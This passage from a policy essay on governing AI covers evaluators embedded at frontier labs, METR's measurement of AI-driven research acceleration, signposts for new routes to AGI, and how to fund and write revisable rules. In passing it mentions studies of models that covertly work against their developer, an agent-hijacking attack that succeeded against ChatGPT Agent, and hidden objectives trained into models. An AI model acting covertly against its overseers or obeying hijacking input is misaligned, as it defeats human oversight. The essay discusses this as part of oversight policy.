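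The danger to employees is real. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Mowshowitz leaves open whether the firings were justified, but thinks they could discourage others. SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people an employee may safely tell.

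Whistleblower laws are also better suited to reporting danger than to reporting a change of route. Suppose a researcher sees a colleague train a strong model on a hundredth of the usual data. The researcher has seen no imminent catastrophe and no breach of the law, so telling the government might simply violate a confidentiality agreement. A legislature could protect anyone who gives a designated office technical facts about a large, unexplained gain. Companies would reasonably object that this exposes their most valuable secrets, so the office would need strict rules about who could see them.

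### Audits and government testing

An outside audit usually checks whether a company follows its own safety framework and whether the evidence supports its claims. The EU Code commits signatories to using independent evaluators in most cases, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. METR has done similar work by agreement. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. The report also relied substantially on evidence that METR noted was not public, so a government official without access to it would have had trouble reaching the same judgment.

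Government testers can find dangers that a company has missed. In 2025, experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the attack worked about half the time.

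OpenAI had agreed to this testing voluntarily. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, the documentation did not mention any safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the company might have run some anyway, but outsiders had no way to know. Because DeepSeek published the weights, a government could test the model after release but could no longer stop anyone from using it.

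### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside evaluators to work alongside their staff. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company set four conditions for a good evaluator: expertise, independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. The last has caused the most trouble. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

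The evaluators ended up with very different rights:

| Evaluator | Task and access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company computers, office space and internal tools, roughly like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Its own findings, without a veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute them |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
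| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developer | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | General findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

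METR is also working at OpenAI, on misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the one it had proposed.

Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This unusual restriction prevents a misunderstood remark from becoming a published finding, but it also gives OpenAI considerable influence over its employees' testimony.

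Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for this work exist yet, assessors can ask to speak to more people, and it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is the main thing a bank examiner would do.

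Both companies choose their own examiners, so a critical evaluator may fear losing access. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free use of their models. Giving evaluators access also creates new targets for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

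Under the Anthropic arrangement, METR's team can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models, which makes a change of route harder to notice. The company has good commercial reasons for this, but a new architecture is one of the things a government would most want to hear about. METR could still notice that a model had improved unexpectedly, but it couldn't find out why. As a modest remedy, Anthropic could tell a few cleared officials whenever it fundamentally changes its learning method, without having to publish the details.

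### METR's measurement of research speed at Anthropic

Under a separate agreement, METR produced the most detailed public study of how much AI is speeding up AI research. It worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its assessment on November 5. Mowshowitz quotes it at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors). METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and counts of code written. It also held about 15 interviews on agreed topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

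The published part of the analysis relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. From all its evidence, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

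METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If progress has doubled, AI is adding about 0.8 years of ordinary progress each year and other causes 0.2. METR saw nothing that would clearly stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as more data arrived.

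Someone who could test only public models would have had trouble detecting any of this. Three of the models behind the finding were unreleased, and Anthropic had finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Without its newest internal models, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7. Public data gave some earlier warning. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but it attributed the acceleration to reasoning models and could not show what was happening inside any company.

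Toby Ord, the critic of training thresholds, offers the strongest objection. One of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord estimates a speed-up of about 1.4 times. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's reply that METR's main evidence was material Anthropic had redacted, not the test scores. He may well be right, but outsiders can't check. The index also measures tasks that are easy to grade, so messier work may have sped up less. Even by Ord's estimate, Anthropic is making about 17 months of progress a year.

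Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information. The full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that material had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

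McCandlish's argument is a good one against publication but a much weaker one against showing the full report to a government under secrecy rules. It applies most strongly to information about new methods. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk of misaligned agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it points out. Companies apparently give an evaluator more freedom to discuss whether their models misbehave than to discuss how they are improving those models.

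The study also exposed a problem with thresholds. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for research acceleration at two years of progress in one. In August, its public risk report put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private data and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from its next models.

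The August statement was literally true, but an estimate with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the true value is above or below 2. A government that sets such a threshold should decide how to treat this uncertainty. It could require action once the upper end of the interval passes 2, which would bring earlier warnings but more false ones, or wait until the lower end does, which would delay action.

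### Have RAND's triggers been met?

RAND recommends tying plans to observable events. For example, it says planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far off if AI systems can complete multiweek software projects autonomously, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

By late 2026, AI had met the software condition for projects with a clear specification and automatic tests. The translation of a 500,000-line program in under two weeks, described earlier, would have taken a human team far longer. According to the website 4o4-ai, METR and Epoch AI also published preliminary results from the MirrorCode project, with a title citing evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. RAND's wording doesn't specify what kind of project counts or how often the AI has to succeed, so someone who wants to delay a reassessment can point to open-ended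 projects, where AI does worse. A usable condition would specify a set of secret test projects, a success rate and an independent tester.

In August, AI had probably not met the research condition, at least at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but is still much worse at choosing goals. Claude's share of the work has risen so quickly that it could pass half between annual reviews.

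This share is easy to confuse with other large numbers. AI writes most of the new code at some frontier developers, and METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up to AI, but neither means that AI does most of the research. In July, METR (2026) calculated how an eightfold increase in code might affect researchers' total output. If they used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic model implies that their output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old code, and that AI doesn't help with the rest of the job.

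Staff opinions are worse evidence. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers very little weight, and its own earlier work provides a good reason. In 2025, it randomly assigned 246 tasks from 16 experienced software developers to be done with or without AI tools. The developers thought the tools had made them 20% faster, but they had been 19% slower, according to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*. The tools have improved a lot since then, though people may be no better at judging their effect.

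METR then had trouble repeating the experiment. By February, the sample in METR (2026) lacked many of the tasks where developers expected AI to help most, as well as some of the keenest AI users. METR attributed this mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI, though it had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. A good measure had become less reliable because the technology was succeeding, and benchmarks have a similar problem. RAND notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. A monitoring agency should therefore start work on a replacement before the current test stops being useful, and run both for a while so that it can link the two sets of results.

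Monitoring also has to happen more than once a year. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that measured the length of software tasks the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate. That length grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025, a rate of more than sixfold a year. Their *International AI Safety Report*, backed by 30 countries, needed an update after nine months.

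### Signposts for each route

RAND's triggers concern speed and would give little indication of which method was producing it. The table lists a suggested signpost for each of the eight routes described earlier. The numbers are starting points that an agency should adjust with experience.

| Route | Signpost | Source | Frequency | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining | Two frontier developers get much less from a larger run than scaling laws predict | Confidential reports | Quarterly | Review rules that assume larger runs are more dangerous |
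| More reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use | Scores rise sharply while pretraining runs stay the same size | Independent benchmark trackers, developers' compute figures | Monthly | Retest older models with more computation |
| World models | A robot does unfamiliar household or factory jobs as reliably as a new employee | Trials that officials attend | Twice a year | Commission tests for physical actions |
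| Learning from experience | A system trained without human text matches frontier models at practical work | Developer briefings, independent trials | Quarterly | Replace one-time tests with repeated ones |
| Neurosymbolic systems | A small team beats frontier models on secret problems in several fields | Test sets that the agency keeps private | Twice a year | Find out which language model the system needs, and test the combination |
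| Brain-like designs | A system learns a broad skill from about as much data as a person needs | Papers, shared code, tips from researchers | Weekly | Try to reproduce the result in a secure laboratory |
| Many agents | A group completes a dangerous task that its members fail alone | Incident reports, model providers | Monthly | Test groups as well as single models |
| Automated AI research | AI does more than half of research work from start to finish at any frontier developer | Evaluators inside companies | Monthly | Check every other signpost more often |

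The signpost for reinforcement learning appeared in 2025. The others would need trials, private test sets or reporting duties that mostly don't exist yet.

When a system needs little compute, an agency should first allow for ordinary progress in algorithms. If that progress cuts the compute needed by about two-thirds a year, as estimated earlier, a model that matches last year's best with a third of the compute is on trend, while one that needs only a hundredth is about three years ahead. DeepSeek's V3, which caused great surprise, took roughly a sixth of the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, released 21 months earlier. The trend would have predicted about a seventh for equal performance. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so it was somewhat ahead of the trend, but not by enough to suggest a new kind of learning.

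Progress in learning from less data is harder to track, because companies rarely disclose exactly what they trained on. A government could run a regular contest in which every entrant gets the same small collection of text or the same few hours of practice, and then takes a secret test. A sudden jump in the results would be worth investigating even if the winning system was useless as a product. However, contests only attract people who want attention, so a group that thought it had found a way to build AGI might stay away.

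Money and researchers move before results appear. As with Ineffable Intelligence, these moves are a good guide to which companies to visit, but they are poor evidence that the companies' methods work. An agency can also learn from what researchers stop publishing. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb. An agency could keep a list of researchers who study unusual learning methods and ask questions when several of them stop publishing or join the same company.

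None of this would reliably catch the small group that Byrnes describes. To get a tip from one of its members, the government needs an office that researchers know about and trust. If the agency reproduces a cheap and powerful method, others will have reason to steal it, so the agency should decide in advance who may see the result.

### False alarms and unread reports

A long list of signposts produces false alarms. Suppose an agency follows 20 signposts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one that year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Waiting until two signposts go off reduces the chance of a false alarm to 26%, but the agency would also miss more real changes of route. If a real change had a 50% chance of setting off each of four signposts independently, at least one would go off 94% of the time and at least two only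 69% of the time.

The agency can avoid much of this trade-off by matching its response to the evidence. One signpost should lead to a few phone calls and perhaps a test. Two signposts that rely on different sources could justify a formal reassessment and a warning to ministers, who then decide whether to use stronger powers. RAND similarly prefers several imperfect signals to a single definitive measure. The agency should publish its false alarms afterward where it can, since honest mistakes are easier to defend when they have been explained.

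Reports can also pile up unread. Anthropic's August risk report was 186 pages long, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, and other companies have similar reporting duties. Evaluators inside a company have even more to read. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and worries that the problems will be in whatever it doesn't reach. Krell sells security services, but the team's size relative to its workload supports his concern.

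A government can reduce how much its officials have to read by having every covered developer fill out the same short form each quarter. The form might ask how the developer divided its compute between pretraining, reinforcement learning and running its models, what share of its research AI did from start to finish, how far its best internal model was ahead of its best public one, and whether it had changed its basic learning method. Officials could then compare companies quickly and read the long reports only when an answer had changed, though they would still need people who understand the answers.

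Someone in government should also have the right to read what companies redact. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress obtain METR's full report on Anthropic, by subpoena if necessary. That might work once, but a subpoena depends on politicians knowing that a report exists and caring about what it contains. A standing right of access for a few cleared officials would also cover reports that get no press coverage.

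## Funding research across several routes

A government can learn from monitoring that AI development has taken a new route, but it then needs people who know how to test and control the new kind of system. That knowledge takes years to build, so someone has to fund the research before anyone knows whether it will be needed.

### What "diverse research" can mean

A funder that supports diverse AI research may be paying for any of three kinds of work:

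- *Safety research for the current approach* tries to make today's models more reliable and easier to control, for instance by finding out what happens inside them.
- *Safety research for other routes* looks at problems such as how to test a system that keeps learning after its release.
- *Capability research on other routes* tries to make a different method work at all.

A research budget can look diverse because it covers many fields, even when it depends on a single route to AGI. For example, if sixty grants to mathematicians, economists and psychologists all fund studies of language models, most of the projects could lose their value together when the route changes.

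Capability research on other routes can give society a working alternative if language models prove impossible to control, and it can give safety researchers a real system on which to test their ideas. But it could also open a route more dangerous than the current one. If researchers published a method as cheap as the one Byrnes expects, nobody could withdraw it. Capability research makes a route more likely to lead to AGI, while the main risk of safety research is wasting money and talent on a route that never does.

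### Splitting a safety budget

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the current approach has a 0.7 probability of leading to AGI, learning from experience 0.2 and brain-like designs 0.1. Safety research on these routes already receives 90, 5 and 5 units of money, and a funder has 20 more to spend. It values the research at

*V* = 0.7 ln *F*₁ + 0.2 ln *F*₂ + 0.1 ln *F*₃

where each *F* is a route's total funding. Because of the logarithm, going from 5 units to 10 helps a route as much as going from 90 to 180.

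One more unit of funding for a route raises *V* by roughly the route's probability divided by its existing funding. At the start, that is 0.008 for the current approach, 0.04 for learning from experience and 0.02 for brain-like designs. The funder therefore begins with learning from experience, then divides the remaining money between it and brain-like designs once another unit would add the same amount through either. The money runs out when their totals reach 20 and 10. At that point, another unit would add 0.01 through either route, still more than the 0.008 it would add through the current approach. The best split therefore gives 15 units of new money to learning from experience, 5 to brain-like designs and none to the current approach. This raises *V* by 0.35, compared with 0.14 if the current approach got all the new money.

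This result occurs because the current approach has 70% of the probability but 90% of the existing funding. It would start to receive a share if its probability rose above 75% and the probabilities of the other two approaches stayed in a two-to-one ratio.

If the likely route is also the nearest one, some work on the others can wait. If this halved the value of funding them now, the current approach would get almost half the new money. However, a funder that starts late can't quickly hire experienced researchers.

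Research on an unbuilt system may also prove useless, because nobody can test it yet. If work on both of the less likely routes has only a one in four chance of applying to the real system, most of the new money should go to the current approach. If only the brain-like work has odds that low, all the new money can go to research on learning from experience.

| Assumption | Current approach | Learning from experience | Brain-like designs |
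|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Funding the two less likely routes now is worth half as much | 8.8 | 9.1 | 2.1 |
| Work on the two less likely routes has a 1 in 4 chance of applying | 17.3 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Only brain-like work is doubtful, with a 1 in 10 chance of applying | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The logarithm overstates the value of small sums, since a team below a certain size may achieve nothing. The example also leaves out overlap between routes. Restricting what a system can access is useful on most routes, so some research budgeted under the current approach would also help if AGI arrived by another.

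### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research, has a £59 million program that began with an alternative way to deploy AI. People would write a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid and specify what counts as safe. An AI system would propose how to run the grid and supply a proof that its plan met the specification. Simple, trusted software would then check the proof. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the program's current thesis, describes the original hope that governments would agree that powerful AI should be deployed only through such "gatekeepers".

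ARIA intended to give £18 million to one nonprofit to develop the specialized machine learning. A first phase supported up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page. David Dalrymple, then the program's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) why the second phase never happened. Every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and he thought that many of the abilities the nonprofit would develop would soon arrive anyway. When he told colleagues that he would probably select no one, the agency's technology chief suggested stopping immediately, and ARIA did.

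The £18 million went to tools that help AI agents write software with proofs that it is correct. ARIA also canceled a second round of projects on physical systems and moved its applications work toward cybersecurity. Its reasons were that dangerous dual-use AI had become openly available, contrary to the program's assumptions, and that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. By then, one of the earlier projects had interviewed more than 80 people in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of their work, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* overview.

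Stopping was probably the right decision. ARIA had used small awards to find out whether a large one made sense, and it moved the money while the program still had two years to run. The new tools may also stay useful after a change of route better than most safety research, because a proof checker works the same way whatever kind of AI wrote the proof. But ARIA now relies on frontier agents to find the proofs, which is the hard part. Ammann lists as open questions whether alignment methods will keep working across paradigm changes and whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030, about three years after the program ends in late 2027.

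### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, spread its alignment research funding over many small projects. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 for their relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and team, helped those applicants improve their plans, and funded 60 after expert review. Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million and totaled £27 million, an average of about £450,000 a project. CIFAR, the Canadian research organization that supports the fund, also announced up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon.

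The grantees include economists at Yale and MIT who study how incentives and limits on memory could shape an AI system's behavior, and Stanford physicists trying to make training results more predictable. Predictable training could help on any route that uses neural networks. However, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* groups its questions by academic discipline, and neither the document nor the selection criteria require the portfolio to cover several routes to AGI. OpenAI, which has a large stake in the current approach, supplied £5.6 million. Nothing suggests that it influenced the choice of grantees, but a public funder that wants a hedge should reserve part of its budget for research on other routes.

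### LawZero's large bet

One Alignment Project grant went to LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero started in June 2025 with US$30 million in philanthropic money, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany for researchers, a Berlin office and its own computing infrastructure. The two countries are contributing roughly equal amounts, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero could therefore receive around six times as much as all 60 Alignment Project grantees together.

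LawZero's "Scientist AI" is supposed to predict without wanting anything. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design:

1. Software labels most training text as something that somebody said. The system would learn that a company claimed its drug was safe, for example, and would have to work out whether the claim was true.
2. A predictor learns to estimate how likely a statement is, given all this evidence. Training never rewards it for what happens after someone uses its answers.
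3. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail estimates how much the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with saying nothing. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer.

A proof shows that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a serious disaster, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The argument is that such patterns are rare among the predictors that training could produce, and that nothing in training favors them.

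The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. It also measures danger by what a perfect reasoner could infer from the data, so a hazard that the data don't reveal could still get through. The paper lists requirements for the labeling software but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. The authors acknowledge that someone could still build the predictor into a system that does pursue goals. Funding this work therefore supports capability research on another route as well as safety research, even though the design aims at safety from the start. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

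### American programs

The two American programs closest to this subject are much newer. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, created CLARA to combine machine learning closely with automated logical reasoning. DARPA's *CLARA* page says the usual industry practice of attaching a reasoning component to a language model gives only weak assurance. CLARA is a small hedge, with each award limited to $2 million for a feasibility study and a proof of concept, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts*. DARPA (2026) set a target start date of June 22, 2026, so the program is very unlikely to have produced results yet.

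AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the National Science Foundation (NSF), covers interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack. Its research challenges draw partly on a workshop with eight frontier AI companies (DARPA, 2026). That should make the work useful soon, but it also ties the program to those companies' methods. Projects will receive between $750,000 and $3 million, according to *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026). In August, the AI Forge website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

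NSF has also announced $100 million for five AI research institutes and their central hub, and $75 million toward open AI infrastructure for science, to which Nvidia added $77 million. These programs support many scientific uses of AI, but that doesn't mean they support several routes to AGI.

### Ways to pay

| Method | When it works well | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Open grants | Many people have ideas that cost little to try | Reviewers prefer familiar work, and the sums are too small for large experiments |
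| Prizes | Anyone can test whether an entry succeeds | Nobody can write a fair test, or only rich teams can afford to enter |
| Focused research organizations | One goal needs a full-time team for several years | The staff keep the project alive after the idea has failed |
| Public compute | Researchers have good ideas but too few chips | Most users run standard language models |

A prize lets a funder reward success without guessing which design will work, as long as there is a clear test of success. In 2004, DARPA offered $1 million in a desert race for driverless cars, and no vehicle finished the course. The next year five did, and a Stanford team won $2 million. Nobody has an equally clear test of whether a powerful AI system is safe, so safety prizes work best for narrower goals, such as detecting a hidden objective that the organizers have trained into a model.

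A *focused research organization* is a nonprofit with one technical goal and, usually, a fixed lifetime. LawZero is similar but has a broader mission. The US government can already fund whole teams at this scale through NSF's X-Labs program. The program can pay up to $50 million a year, according to Granted AI, but the topic it names is quantum systems.

NSF launched a public compute program, the pilot National AI Research Resource, in 2024. According to the House Science Committee (2026), it gives researchers and educators access to chips and data. This helps academics compete on methods that need a lot of computation, but it does little for world models that lack video data or for a brain-like design that lacks an algorithm. If the government wants compute to support several routes, it has to reserve some for each.

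A funder can combine these methods in stages, first offering open grants to find ideas, then funding a larger team for whichever idea passes early tests. ARIA's short proposal phase and LawZero's growth from philanthropic to public money both roughly follow this pattern, though Canada and Germany committed money before Scientist AI had a working product.

### Does public money add anything?

RAND's argument for a research portfolio in the race with China mainly supports funding capability research, the kind most likely to create a new danger. The argument for funding safety research on several routes is stronger, and it applies whether or not there is a race.

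Investors already pay for much of the capability research. *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025) describes a dispute over whether the private sector can finance huge investments in AI alone or governments must coordinate them. For alternative methods, the private sector has largely shown that it can. The six companies discussed earlier raised about $3.5 billion, so a public grant of $20 million for similar work would add only about 0.6%. That $20 million could instead fund at least 30 projects of the Alignment Project's average size to research how to make those companies' systems safe.

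Private funding leaves gaps. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announcement argues that companies neglect some problems because the answers have no immediate commercial use. A system designed never to act for itself may also be harder to sell than an agent. Public funders can also require grantees to share safety results, which a start-up may keep secret.

Adam Marblestone worries that some capability research is better left undone. He told Transformer that AI based more closely on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous", and that the world may have "dodged a bullet" by commercializing models trained on human text first. He is comparing today's models with systems nobody has built, so the evidence is thin. Supporters of capability research can reply that if someone will develop this kind of AI anyway, careful people should do it first.

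Both arguments depend on what would happen without the grant. Public money has little effect on when a method arrives if investors are already spending billions on it, but could be decisive if they are spending almost nothing. If Marblestone is right, funding these neglected methods would also do the most harm. A government should therefore want a specific reason to think a neglected method would be safer before paying to develop it, and a lack of other funding is not such a reason. Scientist AI and CLARA at least offer one.

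### Protective technology first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a general rule for such choices, *differential technological development*. The rule is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them. Society may be unable to stop a dangerous technology permanently, but it can influence the order in which technologies arrive.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related idea called *d/acc* in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. Buterin wants faster progress in defenses against disease, cyberattacks and misinformation, and in physical infrastructure that can withstand disasters. He prefers defenses that work without a central authority deciding who deserves protection. In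 a 2025 follow-up, he also discussed legal liability and a way to pause large-scale computing, in case defenses alone can't keep up with AI.

ARIA's cybersecurity work fits this idea well. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a firewall with a mathematical proof of correctness, to protect power grids and water systems that communicate over the internet. Such a firewall would help whether the attacker used a language model or something nobody has invented yet. A funder that can't agree on probabilities for the routes could start with such work.

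Protective research is harder to separate from dangerous research than the principle suggests. Dalrymple expects frontier companies to train their next models on ARIA's tools, and he welcomes this because better models would make the tools more useful. But a model that is better at proving software correct may also be better at finding flaws in it. Erwin Gianchandani of the NSF similarly expects AI Forge to advance AI capabilities, although it mostly covers safety topics.

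A grant application could estimate how much a project would speed up both defensive and offensive capabilities. If it brought secure software forward by two years and automated hacking by six months, defenders would gain 18 months. If the figures were reversed, defenders would lose 18 months, and the funder should reject the project or keep the work secret. The estimates would be rough, but reviewers could at least debate them before the results were public.

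### How a hedge fails

Grantees working on other routes can drift back to language models without anyone deciding that they should, because the models are convenient, reviewers understand them, and frontier companies pay well. A project on learning from experience might begin with a language model to save time, then spend its remaining years fixing that model's faults. To catch this, the funder could have an outside reviewer assess each year which of every project's results would still matter if language models were no longer the leading approach. The part of the budget reserved for other routes is no longer a hedge if more than half of its projects have no such results.

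A more precise warning sign for LawZero would be training on users' approval to compete with commercial chatbots. Its safety argument requires that training never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers, so the argument would no longer apply. LawZero's plan to start with a guardrail for models such as Claude and Gemini is reasonable, and would become a warning sign only if Scientist AI never went beyond that use.

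Changing direction can also be correct, as it probably was for ARIA. The funder should record what it has learned, which risks it no longer hedges against, and whether anyone else now covers them. Otherwise, an official a few years later may believe that the government still funds a route it has abandoned.

Irregular funding can also end a hedge across research routes. UK AISI said that applications for the Alignment Project's next round would open in summer 2026. It later stated on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar program was unlikely that year, though other academic grants would follow. A language-model researcher can usually find another employer between rounds, but someone who has spent two years on the safety of a less popular method may have to change subject.

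Capability projects need a different safeguard because they can succeed before anyone knows how to control the resulting system. The grant contract should specify in advance which result would stop normal publication, such as a system that learns a broad skill from as little data as a person needs. Researchers who reach that result would report it privately to a designated office and wait for a safety review before sharing the method or training a larger version.

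## Writing rules that can be revised

Monitoring and research can show a government that one of its rules no longer fits, but somebody needs the legal power to change it. A *misspecified rule* is one whose wording fails to cover the risk its drafters had in mind, or covers something they did not intend it to. Any rule for AGI may become misspecified if the route to AGI changes, so its drafters should decide in advance who may correct it and who may object.

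The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 shows how a legal definition can fail to keep up with technology. Congress expected people to copy music on digital tape recorders, so it required each machine to block copies of copies and charged the makers a royalty. The act's definition covered only machines designed or marketed mainly for recording music, which excluded personal computers. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that a portable MP3 player was outside the act too, because it copied its songs from a computer. The definition was in the statute, so only Congress could have updated it, and Congress never did.

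### Leaving definitions to an agency

A legislature can write the duty into the statute and tell an agency to define whom it covers. Winter and Bullock recommend this approach for defining "frontier model", because an agency can update a regulation faster than a legislature can amend a law. In the United States, the agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues a final version, which companies can challenge in court. The process often takes more than a year.

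American courts have also become less willing to let agencies decide large questions. The Supreme Court now expects Congress to speak clearly before an agency settles a matter of great economic or political importance, and since 2024 judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. But the 2024 ruling accepted that Congress can expressly authorize an agency to define a term. A drafter should therefore write "the agency shall define" rather than use a vague phrase and hope the agency may interpret it. Winter and Bullock accept that agencies answer to voters less directly than legislatures do. They would limit the scope of the power and keep elected politicians in charge of oversight.

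The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would review that threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold because they reduce the computation needed for dangerous abilities. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If better algorithms cut the necessary computation by two-thirds a year, as estimated earlier, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about a sixteenth of that after two and a half years.

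Letting officials raise a threshold but not lower it reassures small companies that no official can bring them under the law without a vote. Winter and Bullock think SB 1047's cost test probably had the same purpose. A legislature could offer most of this reassurance and still let officials lower the threshold, for example by making each reduction expire unless the legislature confirms it.

### What the European Commission can change

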